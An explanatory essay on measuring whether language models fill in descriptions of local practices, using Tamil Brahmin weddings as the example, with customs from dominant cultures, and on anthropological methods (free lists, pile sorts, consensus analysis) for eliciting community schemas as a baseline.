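# Measuring whether language models default to majority-culture schemas when describing local practices

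## What it means to default to a dominant culture's schema

People who ask a large language model to describe weddings, funerals, meals and festivals from around the world rarely specify everything the answer will contain. Someone who asks for a paragraph on a wedding in Chennai does not say what the bride wears, who walks in with whom, or which act makes the couple married. The model has to supply those details, and what it supplies when the request leaves them open is its default. Researchers who study cultural bias in AI want to know whose customs these defaults follow, and in particular whether a model describing one community's practice fills the gaps with the customs of another community that books, films and websites cover more fully.

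Psychologists and anthropologists studied gap-filling of this kind in people long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Schemas, scripts and cultural models

A schema is a mental structure that represents what normally belongs to a kind of thing or event. People use it to fill in what they aren't told. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought the idea into memory research with *Remembering* (1932). In the book's best-known experiments, Bartlett gave English readers "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a young man joins a war party, realises that his companions are ghosts, goes home and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. Each reader read the story twice, then wrote it down from memory about fifteen minutes later and again after longer intervals, in some cases years. In another version, each reader's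 retelling became the next reader's text.

The retellings became shorter and more English. Canoes turned into boats and seal hunting into fishing. The ghosts tended to drop out or gain a sensible explanation, and the black thing became foam at the mouth or a departing soul. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story when they recall it, using a few remembered details and their own sense of how things usually go. The readers made two kinds of change that also matter for language models. Omissions leave out part of the original practice or story, and intrusions add something from the more familiar schema. Bartlett mostly presented examples rather than statistics, so the experiments are better evidence that such changes happen than of how often they do.

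A schema for an event is called a script. Roger Schank, an AI researcher, and Robert Abelson, a social psychologist, developed the term in *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977) to help computer programs understand stories. In their standard example, a story says that John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster, pays and leaves, and readers assume that he also sat down and ate. A script contains the usual roles (customer, waiter, cook), the usual objects (menu, food, bill) and the order of the steps. A wedding has all of these too, so a description of one can go wrong by borrowing a role, an object or a step from another culture's script, or by putting the right steps in the wrong order.

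In the 1980s and 1990s, anthropologists including Roy D'Andrade, Dorothy Holland, Naomi Quinn and Claudia Strauss studied whose script a given script is, under the name "cultural models". A cultural model is a schema that most members of a group share and have learned from one another. *Cultural Model Theory and Consensus Analysis*, an introduction to a set of journal articles in this tradition, explains that mental models become cultural ones when people share them. One of those articles, on courtship, treats an order of events as typical if most people recognise it as typical among their peers.

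D'Andrade added the condition that members of a group who share a schema also know that the others share it. They can therefore leave most of it unsaid, which complicates measurement. A Tamil grandmother describing a wedding to her niece, for example, will not explain that there is a fire. Strauss and Quinn, in *A Cognitive Theory of Cultural Meaning* (1997), traced the sharing to experience: people who have sat through similar weddings build up similar associations. On this account, the local schema, meaning the cultural model that a community holds of its own practice, consists of what members agree on. A priest's handbook or an old ethnography is evidence of that schema, but neither can replace asking the members, for instance by having each of them list everything that belongs to a wedding.

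### Three scripts for a wedding

The example from here on is the wedding of Tamil Brahmins, a Hindu community of south India whose traditional occupation is the priesthood. The Institute of Mathematical Sciences' *Salient Features of a Hindu Marriage Ceremony in Southern India* describes it step by step. After some preliminary rites, the wedding proper opens with the Kashi Yatra, the "journey to Benares". The groom sets out on foot for the holy city, carrying an umbrella, a walking stick, a fan, a holy book and a bag of rice. The bride's father stops him at the gate, talks him out of going and offers his daughter's hand. The couple then exchange garlands while relatives try to lift them out of each other's reach. They sit on a decorated swing while women of both families sing and feed them milk and bananas. The bride sits on her father's lap as he gives her away, and her mother pours water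 to show her assent. The groom ties the thali, a yellow thread with gold pendants, around the bride's neck. He then guides her foot through seven steps by the sacred fire and places it on a grinding stone. After lunch the couple play games, such as hunting for a ring in a pot.

*Examination of Marriage Ritual Among Selected Groups in South India*, an Oxford thesis from the 1960s that compares older ethnographic descriptions caste by caste, confirms most of this. It traces the mock pilgrimage to a rite that once marked the end of a young man's religious study and that families later moved to just before the wedding. It also distinguishes the seven steps and the gift of the bride, which come from Sanskrit ritual texts that Brahmins across India follow, from the thali, a southern custom absent from those texts.

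The sources describe closely matching actions in the Kashi Yatra but give different explanations of its meaning. In the account from the Institute of Mathematical Sciences, the groom is leaving for higher education. In Outlook Traveller's *Of Fire And Flowers*, he appears dressed as an ascetic and announces a life of learning and renunciation. A scorer who relied on one of these texts and marked "he leaves to study" as an error would penalise an explanation that some Tamil Brahmins may well give.

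The first script that could displace this one is the north Indian wedding of Hindi cinema. Rachel Dwyer argues in *Open* that cinema created the idea of an "Indian" wedding, at least for north India, although every community has its own ceremonies. Its elements include the baraat (the groom's procession), songs about mehndi (henna), the sangeet (an evening of song and dance), the hiding of the groom's shoes and the sad songs of the bride's departure. At one wedding Dwyer attended, the groom rode in the baraat on a white mare. Kapur (2009), in *An "Arranged Love" Marriage*, reports that after the wedding films of the 1990s, Indian wedding websites advised clients to watch Bollywood for ideas on outfits, staging and dance numbers. A visitor's account from the Sigur Center describes a Marwadi wedding in Jaipur where the sangeet included choreographed dances by both families and pictures of the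 couple as Bollywood stars. Myrvold, writing on Punjab, reports that Hindu and Jain couples marry by circling the fire seven times, and Sikh couples by circling the scripture four times.

The second candidate is the white wedding. *What Every Girl Dreams Of* (Shrout, 2010) dates it to the mid-nineteenth century, when middle-class Americans adopted formal, expensive rituals around a bride in white. In the University of Illinois' *White Weddings* (2004), the historian Elizabeth Pleck credits Queen Victoria's white satin gown with starting the fashion. *Cinderella Dreams*, by Otnes and Pleck, has a chapter on the lavish wedding's spread around the world, and the publisher's summary lists the familiar parts: the gown, the diamond, the tiered cake, the attendants, the rice, the bouquet toss and the honeymoon. The encyclopedia entry *Wedding Costume* treats the bride in white or off-white as the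 urban standard worldwide.

| | Tamil Brahmin | Filmed north Indian | White wedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Kashi Yatra; garlands; the swing | Mehndi, sangeet, baraat | Diamond ring; entry with attendants |
| Bride's dress | Nine-yard sari, which she changes into partway through | Red and gold lehenga (long skirt) | White gown and veil |
| Binding act | Thali; seven steps | Seven circuits of the fire | Vows and rings |
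| Play and leave-taking | Ring-in-a-pot and other games | Shoe-hiding; the bride's farewell | Cake, bouquet toss, honeymoon |

Some of these differences are easy to miss. Seven steps beside a fire sound much like seven circuits around it, and most outsiders would not notice if a description swapped one for the other. Other elements appear in both scripts. Guests throw rice at white weddings, and *Examination of Marriage Ritual Among Selected Groups in South India* describes rice-throwing at Tamil Brahmin weddings too, so rice in a model's description doesn't show which script the model used.

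The example also shows that "majority culture" can be global or national. A model might describe a Tamil wedding with bridesmaids and a cake, which is a global default, or with a sangeet and a groom on a mare, which is a national one. A test that looks only for American elements would score the second description as a success, since everything in it is Indian. The word "majority" is loose at both levels, because it refers here to how widely a script has circulated. Punjabis are a small minority of Indians, yet Quartz's *What are the different types of Indian weddings* calls the Punjabi wedding the template for Indian weddings generally. Maheshwari, in *The changing ideas of big fat Indian wedding*, found that an image search for "Indian wedding" returned only women with henna, Punjabi bridal bangles and red and gold lehengas.

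Whether a script is local or dominant also depends on which group it is compared with. Tamil Brahmins are well documented, and Fuller and Narasimhan (2012), in *Marriage in modern India*, describe their long move from village landholding into towns and professional work. Their script may be the dominant one for other Tamil castes. The older ethnographies behind the Oxford thesis mention no ceremonial gift of the bride by her father among the region's non-Brahmin castes, where the mother's brother has the larger role. A model that added the father's gift to one of those weddings would make the same kind of mistake as one that added a sangeet to a Tamil Brahmin wedding.

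Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found similar cases in *TALES* when they showed people in India stories that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written about their own communities. One participant read about a groom who pretends to renounce the world and objected that this custom, the Kashi Yatra, "is not a ritual in our culture". Another pointed out that a story about a Kolkata wedding used the pan-Indian word "rangoli" for floor decorations that Bengalis call "alpana". The Tamil Brahmin wedding is therefore a fairly easy test, and a model that describes it well may still do badly on communities with less written about them.

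### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis can now take a form that evidence could defeat. When a model describes a community's practice, it inserts elements of the dominant schema, and leaves out elements of the local schema, more often than members of the community do when they write the same description. Let *I* be the average number of intrusions per description and *O* the average share of local elements missing from it. The hypothesis then makes two claims:

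*I*(model) > *I*(members) and *O*(model) > *O*(members)

Identifying a default depends mostly on comparing the model's descriptions with those of community members. Members omit things too, for D'Andrade's reason that nobody needs to state what everyone knows. They also "intrude" customs from other cultures, because customs travel. Outlook India's *Band, Baaja, Business* describes the sangeet as a mostly Punjabi event in the 1990s that has since spread all over, overshadowing local customs. Suppose that 30 of 100 Tamil Brahmins, asked to describe a typical wedding in their community, mention a sangeet. A model that mentions one in 30 of 100 descriptions reflects a change in the custom, whereas a model that mentions one in 80 of 100 is defaulting to the dominant culture's schema.

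Without that baseline, error counts are hard to interpret. Bhagat and colleagues had 108 annotators mark up 540 stories by six models, and 88% of the stories contained at least one misrepresentation. This is good evidence that the models serve these readers poorly. But the figure also counts spelling mistakes and plot errors, and the annotators marked no stories by human writers, so it doesn't show how much more often the models use another culture's customs than a local author would.

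One of the two inequalities can also hold without the other. If only omissions are high, the description is thin, but no dominant script has replaced the local one. A model that adds a sangeet to an otherwise complete Tamil ceremony has high intrusions without high omissions, which is a milder fault. Either result would count against the hypothesis as stated. Intrusions from the white wedding and from the north Indian wedding also need separate counts, since a model could produce many of the second kind and none of the first.

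Four other things produce descriptions that look similar.

Defaulting to a dominant culture's schema differs from ignorance. A model whose training text never mentioned the Kashi Yatra would also leave it out, and might put a baraat in its place. Asking directly what a Tamil Brahmin groom does with the umbrella distinguishes the two cases. A model that answers correctly but still omits the rite from its descriptions has the information and isn't using it, a pattern that Bhagat and colleagues suspect is common. Bartlett's readers were in a similar position at their first retelling, since they had read about the canoes fifteen minutes earlier. The distinction matters for the remedy because adding text about Tamil weddings to the training data helps a model that lacks the information, but may do little for one that already has it.

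*Western values.* Values concern what people ought to do, while a schema concerns what normally happens. A model could describe the gift of the bride accurately, including the lap and the water, and then remark that the custom treats women as property. Another could share a conservative Tamil family's opinions on marriage and still describe the groom arriving on a horse. Much of the research on cultural bias relies on questionnaires about values, which would detect the first problem but not the second.

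In stereotyping, the model overuses the community's own best-known markers instead of borrowing another community's. One of the GPT-4 stories called filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household, and a reader from the region replied that many people there prefer tea. Bhagat and colleagues classify this as a cliché, separate from oversimplification, the category that covers using "rangoli" in place of "alpana". Clichés exaggerate what is distinctive about a community, while oversimplification erases it. A single score for "cultural accuracy" would not distinguish the two errors, and a developer who tried to fix defaults by adding local colour could easily produce more clichés.

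Some models give vague answers about everything, which can look like defaulting to the dominant culture. "The families gather, the priest recites prayers and everyone enjoys a feast" omits nearly the whole Tamil wedding script, but it also omits nearly the whole Punjabi one. A control is to ask about the dominant culture's wedding with the same prompt wording. If the model leaves out as much of the Punjabi baraat and sangeet as it does of the Tamil Kashi Yatra and swing ceremony, its vagueness has little to do with which culture is dominant.

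These explanations are compatible, and a real model probably shows some of each. A study has to estimate how much of the gap between the model's descriptions and the members' descriptions remains after accounting for the other four.

### How training could produce a default

Developers build a language model in two broad stages, and either could cause this default. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. If those documents mention a horse after "Indian wedding" far more often than an umbrella, the model becomes more likely to mention a horse. Naming the Tamil Brahmins in the request should shift the odds, but perhaps not enough, since "wedding", "bride" and "groom" are still associated with the better-documented scripts. The problem could be worse because people tend not to state what is obvious to them, so a community's own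 writing about its weddings may omit details that a stranger would need.

In post-training, developers adjust the model using example answers and ratings of its output by people or other models. Raters who have never seen a groom argued out of a pilgrimage may mark down an answer that describes this as odd, and prefer one with a familiar procession. Raters who reward easy reading would favour "rangoli" over "alpana" even if they had no opinion about Bengal. Ratings can also narrow the range of a model's answers, so that a script that was only the most common one before post-training appears almost every time afterwards.

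Comparing the same model before and after post-training would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. If intrusions are as frequent before as after, pretraining is enough to explain them. The comparison is rough, though, because a model with only pretraining continues documents rather than following instructions. The experimenter has to rewrite the request as the opening of a document, and the new wording can also change the answers.

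## Eliciting the local schema from people who hold it

To test a model, a researcher must compare its descriptions with a record of what community members think belongs to the practice. Cognitive anthropologists have collected such records since the 1960s. The researcher recruits informants from the community and asks them to list the elements of the practice. After merging different names for the same element, the researcher asks informants to sort the elements and put them in order. The researcher then interviews informants to find elements that nobody thought to list, and has them write the same kind of description that the model will write.

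### Choosing the practice and the informants

A workable choice of practice is narrow enough that most informants have attended several examples, such as Iyer weddings in Chennai over the past ten years. "Indian weddings" is too broad, since no informant has a schema for all of them. "Tamil Brahmin weddings" is better, but Tamil Brahmins divide into Iyers and Iyengars, who follow different religious traditions, and a family in Chennai may do things differently from its cousins in New Jersey. Specifying the period matters because weddings change, and a grandmother may otherwise describe the ones of her youth.

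The wording of the question needs as much care. In *Culture… One Step at a Time*, Gatewood imagines asking four people for five "kinds of American cars". One lists manufacturers, two list particular models and the fourth lists body types such as minivan and convertible. "What belongs to a wedding?" can cause the same confusion, because one person will list rites and another will list dishes. The researcher can avoid this by asking for separate lists of roles, objects and steps.

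The university course exercise *cda exercise* sets a minimum of 20 people for the lists. UXmatters' *Revisiting the Pile Sort Method of User Research* (2014) describes a study in which Susan Weller asked 20 women in urban Guatemala to name all the illnesses they could think of. She then had 24 other women sort the 27 most frequently named illnesses by similarity.

Priests know the ceremony best, but a priest recruited as an informant may well recite the handbook. A sample recruited through a temple will lean towards the devout, and one from a university towards the young and English-speaking. At a minimum, the researcher should record each informant's age, sex and experience of such weddings. Consensus analysis, which infers shared answers from agreement among informants, can then test whether they hold one schema or several.

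### Free lists

A free list is an informant's unprompted list of everything that belongs to a domain, in the order it comes to mind. The interviewer says something like "Please list everything that happens at an Iyer wedding" and writes down the answers in order. Because the researcher supplies no categories, informants can mention elements the researcher had never heard of. For example, someone who knew Indian weddings only from films would not think to put a grinding stone on a questionnaire.

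People enjoy listing less than one might expect. According to Gatewood, they start fast and then slow down sharply, and many apologise for a short list or resent the test of memory. A time limit helps, and ninety seconds is enough for American college students listing fish or hand tools. A topic like a wedding surely needs longer, and a pilot without a limit will show where people stall.

When 14 students in Gatewood's class had 90 seconds to list kinds of fish, they produced 226 entries naming 115 different kinds. Only 43 of these kinds appeared on at least two lists. Goldfish was the most common, with ten mentions. Two students listed clams. A researcher who wants the students' own category should keep the clams, even though a biologist would remove them, and note that the other 12 students didn't list them. Likewise, a researcher collecting wedding customs should keep those a priest would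 call improper and note how many people didn't mention them.

An element's absence from a list is weak evidence that the informant doesn't know it. *Supplementary Interviewing Techniques to Maximize Output in Free Listing Tasks* (Brewer, 2002) notes that people often leave out items they know, because they forget them or don't realise the interviewer wants everything. Reading the list back and asking "What else?" recovers some of these items. The interviewer should mark these additions, since the informant recalled them only with help.

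Next the researcher must decide which entries are the same. One informant writes "oonjal", another "the swing" and a third "jhoola", the Hindi word for it. These decisions can change the counts a great deal. Gatewood's four car lists contain 20 different names. Merging names for the same item, such as "Taurus" and "Ford Taurus", leaves 17. Merging every model into its manufacturer leaves 10 and raises mentions of Ford from one to four, two of them from the same person. Gatewood suggests asking each informant for alternative names straight after the task, or having a few knowledgeable members judge which entries are distinct.

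Careless merging of codes can also hide the cultural defaults a study is trying to measure. "Mangalsutra" is the common north Indian name for a wife's marriage necklace, and an analyst might reasonably code it together with "thali". A model that always wrote "mangalsutra" would then appear to use the local word, although readers in Chennai might object to it much as the Bengali reader objected to "rangoli". It is safest to keep the informant's own word next to the merged code. The seven steps and the seven circuits of the fire also need separate codes.

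### Smith's salience index

Counting how many lists include an element ignores the order of the entries, and people tend to mention what is most prominent to them early. Smith, Furbee and colleagues (1995), in *Salience Counts*, used an index that combines the two when they ranked English colour terms. For each informant, an element scores

(*L* − *r* + 1) / *L*

where *L* is the length of the list and *r* is the element's rank on it. An element that is absent scores 0. The average over all informants is Smith's salience index. Here is an invented example for the Kashi Yatra.

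| Informant | Length of list (*L*) | Rank of Kashi Yatra (*r*) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1 + 1)/5 = 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | (4 − 3 + 1)/4 = 0.5 |
| C | 6 | absent | 0 |

The index is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Leaving informant C out of the average would raise it to 0.75, and this mistake is more serious for rarer elements. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) include invented lists of fruit from 20 people in *AnthroTools*, a guide to their free software for such data. When each fruit's score is averaged over only the people who named it, peach scores the highest of the eight, at 0.875. But only two people named it, so its index over the whole sample is 0.0875, the lowest of the eight. If an informant's list contains the same item twice after merging, the software can, for instance, count only the first mention, because counting both would inflate the index.

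Fish and fruit have no set order, but people asked what happens at a wedding are likely to go through the day from start to finish. If every informant lists the same ten steps in order, the first scores 1 and the last scores 0.1, although everyone mentioned both. The Kashi Yatra comes near the start of the ceremony, so a high index may only reflect its place in the programme. The games after lunch would score low even if they were everyone's favourite part.

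*Two Indices Are Better than One* (Bimler and Uusküla, 2021) treats frequency and average position as separate indicators of prominence, which is the better practice for an event. A study of defaults needs frequency most, because it compares how often a model and the members mention an element. Smith's index is more useful for lists of objects or roles, where chronology has less influence on the order.

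A single figure also doesn't show how much the index depends on who happened to answer. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, recommend reporting an interval with it. One way to get an interval is to draw informants at random from the sample, putting each back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher recalculates the index, repeats the process many times and reports the spread. With the three informants above, the index can range from 0 to 1.

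Increasing the sample size reduces uncertainty slowly. If 10 of 20 informants mention an element, the share in the community could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%, and even 50 out of 100 leaves a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Twenty lists are therefore enough to find the main elements of a wedding, but can establish only large differences between a model and community members.

### Sorting the elements and putting them in order

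Pile sorts show how the elements relate to one another, which free lists don't. Each informant gets a stack of cards, each naming one element, and puts similar ones together. Informants decide what "similar" means and how many piles to make, but they can't put all the cards in one pile or every card in its own. The similarity of two elements is the proportion of informants who put them in the same pile.

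After a pile sort, the interviewer has to ask informants why they grouped the items as they did. Janine, one of Gatewood's example informants, put carp, marlin and shad together because she knew nothing about any of them. Counting them as one pile would imply that she thinks the three fish are similar, so the researcher should record each as its own pile.

For a wedding, a pile sort would show whether people group the Kashi Yatra with the sacred rites or with the ring-in-a-pot game. Published accounts disagree about what the rite means, so the piles and people's reasons for them would be useful evidence. They would also help a scorer judge how serious an omission is, since leaving out one of the couple's games distorts a description less than leaving out every element in the sacred pile.

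Pile sorts are easy to run. Informants enjoy them and can handle 30 to 50 cards. A sample of 30 to 40 informants is enough for highly reliable group results. Pile sorts work less well for comparing individuals, because some people habitually make many small piles and others make a few large ones.

A triad test asks for finer judgements. The informant sees three elements at a time, say the thali, the seven steps and the ring game, and picks the one most different from the other two. Everyone answers the same kind of question, so individuals are easier to compare. The trouble is the number of questions. A complete test of *n* elements requires

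*n*! / (3!(*n* − 3)!)

triads, which is 56 for 8 elements and 120 for 10. Weller's 27 illnesses would have needed 2,925. Designs that present only a balanced selection of triads extend the practical limit to about 25 elements.

Gatewood's 14 students did both a pile sort and a triad task with 19 kinds of fish, and the two sets of similarity scores had a correlation of 0.74, a fair match for such a small group. Since a pile sort gives similar results with less effort, a study meant mainly to detect intrusions can skip the triads.

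Neither task shows the order of events. The simplest way to find it is to give informants the cards again and ask them to lay out a typical wedding from first to last, setting aside cards that don't belong and putting simultaneous events side by side. For each pair of events, the researcher then calculates the share of informants who put one before the other.

Suppose 19 of 20 informants place the Kashi Yatra before the tying of the thali, but only 11 place lunch before the games. A model that puts the thali first has made a mistake, while one that puts the games before lunch has described a wedding many members would recognise. Ordering the steps takes each informant a few minutes, but it doesn't show why a step comes where it does or whether anyone would mind if it moved.

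### What nobody lists

Lists and cards elicit names, but some of what people know about weddings has no name. In a chapter of *Advances in Culture Theory from Psychological Anthropology* (Quinn, 2018), Claudia Strauss quotes the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who said such knowledge becomes "what one sees with, but seldom what one sees", so asking people for it directly tends to fail.

Naomi Quinn interviewed both spouses in 11 American marriages for an average of 15 to 16 hours each, and looked for what a listener would have to assume for their remarks to make sense. *Marriage is a Do-It-Yourself Project* (Quinn, 1981) examines a husband's account of telling his wife that he was going to separate her from her parents. He explained that "it's just two of us in this marriage not four". The argument works only if being married means being a couple and a couple excludes everyone else. Quinn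 calls this passage unusually clear. More often, the analyst has to reconstruct the reasoning from remarks made close to one another and from recurring themes.

Comparing metaphors across speakers can also reveal concepts they share, Quinn (1982) argues in *Metaphors for Marriage in Our Culture*, because speakers choose metaphors to make a point clearer. In the same interviews, one husband said "we forged a lifetime proposition" and also called marriage "a do-it-yourself project". In both metaphors the couple is making something, and Quinn groups them under the idea of building a durable product. Most of the 22 spouses' metaphors fell into two broad classes, one presenting marriage as something that takes effort and the other as a relationship between two people.

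The same kind of reading would work for weddings. An informant might complain that the groom tied the thali almost an hour late. The complaint makes sense only if the tying has a proper time that the family can't change. Nobody would put "the time matters" on a free list, yet members would find a description wrong if it had the groom tie the thali whenever the guests had settled down. Stories about weddings that went badly are probably the best source of such rules, since people mention a rule when someone breaks it.

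It is hard to say how much the results depend on the analyst. The sociologist Ann Swidler interviewed Americans about love and marriage at around the same time as Quinn, who reports that their interviewees said strikingly similar things. Yet Swidler concluded that people carry no such shared model in their heads and draw on a "tool kit" of publicly available ideas. Quinn blames this on an unsystematic method that ignored unstated assumptions. Quinn may be right, but the two analysts drew opposite conclusions from similar interviews, so one analyst's reading isn't enough. A second analyst should infer the assumptions separately. The researcher can then turn them into plain statements ("the thali must go on at a fixed time") for other informants to accept or reject.

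Quinn's interviews ran to more than 300 hours, which few studies of language models could match. Interviewing half a dozen informants for an hour each would miss a lot, but it would still be better than assuming the lists are complete.

### Descriptions to compare with the model's

By this stage the researcher has a good inventory of the wedding, but checking the model's descriptions against it would be an unfair test. The inventory pools the memories of many people who were trying to be exhaustive, and no one writing a paragraph would include all of it.

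Suppose the inventory has 40 elements, and a model asked for 150 words mentions 10 of them. Its omission rate is 30/40, or 75%. If members who write 150 words mention 12 on average, they omit 70%, and the gap between the model and the members is five percentage points. If they mention 24, they omit 40%, and the gap is 35 points. The inventory alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how much members themselves leave unsaid.

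Some informants have to write free descriptions, following the same instructions as the model. If the model's prompt asks for 150 words about a local wedding for a reader who has never attended one, theirs should too, because people explain more to a stranger than to a cousin. If they write in Tamil, the researcher should also prompt the model in Tamil. People also write less than instructed, so if their typical answer is 110 words, the researcher should ask the model again for 110.

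The descriptions should come from people who haven't yet made a list or sorted cards, since either task would remind them of elements they would have left out. Weller set a good precedent by having different women do the listing and the sorting. Informants recruited online can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, and a baseline full of such answers would make the model's descriptions look closer to the local schema than they are. Having people write in person or speak their descriptions aloud costs more but mostly prevents this.

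### An attempt in nine countries

In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this programme on a much larger scale. They used an open survey question that asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. They included nine of the survey's 13 countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

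Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into 11 facets of culture: architecture and physical spaces, performance and art, fashion, events, cuisine, important figures, communication, religious rituals, sports, customs, and values and beliefs. The researchers weighted each facet by its share of a country's labels and took the weights as a measure of what people there care about.

They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since superseded, describe the same countries. Each model answered 85 differently worded prompts five times, producing 425 descriptions per country. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked every facet that each description mentioned. A model's weight for a facet was the number of its descriptions that mentioned that facet, divided by the total number of mentions of all facets.

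For GPT-4o and Claude, agreement with local people's weights fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, but Gemini showed no significant trend. The three models also seemed to make the same mistakes. The researchers subtracted the human weights from each model's weights, facet by facet, and found that the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.968, 0.971 and 0.977. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues take this as evidence of a bias that the models share through their training, and suggest that the models' view of culture resembles a tourist's.

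The human weights are the weakest part of the study. Architecture accounts for about 45% of labels on average, ranging from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan. In India, architecture accounts for 48% and cuisine for 1.4%, so on these figures Indians consider buildings about 35 times as important as food, which is hard to believe.

The question may have contributed, since "artifacts" suggests monuments, and the labelling probably did too. One Japanese respondent listed shrines and temples along with a festival of the dead, visits to graves and New Year's visits, and the labels for that answer include architecture. This person may have cared about the buildings chiefly as places where people do these things. The research team checked 258 labelled answers and judged the labels 97% precise, but precision measures how often a label was justified, not how often the labelling model missed one. Team members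 also relied on Google Translate for languages they didn't speak well.

Another problem is that the two sets of labels were produced under different instructions. The prompt in the study's appendix for labelling people's answers tells the model to choose the one category that fits best, and architecture is first on the list. The prompt for labelling the models' descriptions asks for every facet mentioned. Some of the sample survey answers have up to four labels, so it isn't clear how strictly the model followed the first instruction. To the extent that it did, the procedure made people's priorities look concentrated and the models' look evenly spread.

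This also undermines the finding about shared errors. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues describe the models' output as balanced and encyclopedic, meaning it mentions a little of everything. A perfectly even profile would give each of the 11 facets about 9%. Any model with a nearly even profile will appear to greatly undervalue architecture and overvalue most other facets. The errors of any two such models will correlate because the same human weights are subtracted from both profiles.

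A rough calculation shows how strong the effect is. The average human weights have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across the facets. Suppose that two models have nothing in common except an even profile, from which each departs at random by about 2 points. The expected correlation between their errors is

12² / (12² + 2²) = 144/148 ≈ 0.97

which is about what the study found. The models may well share a bias, but this correlation would look the same if they shared only a habit of mentioning everything. Correlating their departures from an even profile, without subtracting the human weights, would be a better test.

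The link with distance from the United States is more interesting, but it rests on nine countries, not including the United States. Part of the trend could come from more concentrated survey answers in the more distant countries, because an even profile fits concentrated weights worse than spread-out ones. However, the same answers produced no trend for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human weights in six of the nine countries, but its results need caution because it also wrote the prompt templates and labelled all the descriptions, including its own.

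The people and the models also had different tasks. People said what mattered most to them in their own culture, while many of the prompts asked a model to describe a country or tell the user everything it knew about it, so an encyclopedic answer is hardly a failure. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend their prompts as similar to what users really ask. That is a fair reason to study those prompts, but we still don't know what people in Japan or Brazil would have written in reply.

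Even with better labels and matched tasks, the facets could not show whether a model defaults to a dominant schema, because they only classify descriptions by topic. A description of a Tamil Brahmin wedding with a Kashi Yatra, songs at the swing and a nine-yard sari would count towards the events, customs, performance and fashion facets. A description with a baraat, a sangeet and a red lehenga instead would count towards the same facets.

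## Testing whether informants share one schema

Free lists, card sorts and interviews produce an inventory of what happens at a wedding, but they don't show that the informants share one schema of it. If half of them mention a rite, the others may know it but have forgotten to mention it, in which case a model that leaves it out has made an omission. Or perhaps only half the families perform the rite, and a model that leaves it out has still described an ordinary wedding.

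A researcher can often tell these situations apart with consensus analysis. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, designed it for an ethnographer who knows neither the right answers to a set of questions nor which informants know them. The method estimates both from how often informants agree with one another.

The researcher first turns the inventory into a questionnaire. Informants might mark statements such as "The bride's father stops the groom at the gate" as true or false of a typical Iyer wedding in Chennai. About half the statements should be ones the researcher expects informants to reject. The north Indian and white weddings are a good source of these ("The groom arrives on a horse"). If most informants accept a statement about the sangeet, the researcher learns that the custom has spread and can avoid counting it against a model.

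### The assumptions

Consensus analysis assumes that all informants share one answer key, with one culturally correct answer to each question. It also assumes that informants answer independently, so that two of them agree only when both know the answer or a guess happens to match, and that the questions are equally difficult, so that an informant has the same chance of knowing each answer.

Real questionnaires rarely meet the last condition, because some questions are harder than others. For example, everyone at a Tamil Brahmin wedding notices the thali, but far fewer notice the grinding stone. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that the method works even when questions differ fairly widely in difficulty, though they advise against relying too heavily on any single question's result. Newer versions of the method also estimate each question's difficulty. *Social learning is critical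 to breastfeeding success*, a field study of pastoralists in rural Namibia, used one of these versions.

Independent answers are much easier to get from people than from language models. With people, a mother and daughter shouldn't fill in the questionnaire at the same table, and nobody should see anyone else's answers.

### Estimating knowledge from agreement

An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability that the informant knows the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know guesses among the *L* possible answers and is right 1/*L* of the time. The probability of a correct answer is therefore *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*. With five possible answers, an informant with a competence of 0.7 will get 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76 of the questions right on average.

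Now take two informants, *i* and *j*. They can give the same answer in several ways:

- Both know it, with probability *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability *D*ᵢ(1 − *D*ⱼ)/*L* + *D*ⱼ(1 − *D*ᵢ)/*L*.
- Neither knows it and their guesses coincide, with probability (1 − *D*ᵢ)(1 − *D*ⱼ)/*L*.

These add up to

Pr(match) = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

The answer key doesn't appear in this equation, which is why the researcher can do without it. Replacing the probability with *M*, the share of questions on which the two informants actually matched, and solving gives

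*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*L*·*M* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge, such as whether Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Students 5 and 9 matched on 34 of the 40, so *M* = 0.85. With two possible answers, the corrected match is (2 × 0.85 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.70. Using data from a group of four students, the method estimated these two students' competences as 0.90 and 0.76, whose product is 0.68.

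One pair of informants gives only a product, so finding the separate competences takes at least three people. Student 2 had a corrected match of 0.35 with student 5 and 0.25 with student 9. From these figures, student 5's competence is

√(0.70 × 0.35/0.25) ≈ 0.99

But student 29 had corrected matches of 0.05 with student 5 and 0.15 with student 9, and using student 29 instead of student 2 gives

√(0.70 × 0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.48

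With only 40 questions, luck affects every match, and different trios contradict one another. *N* informants form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and the method looks for the set of competences that comes closest to fitting all the pairs at once. For the four students, it produced these estimates:

| Student | Estimated from agreement among the four | Estimated from agreement among all 41 | Actual score, corrected for guessing |
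| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
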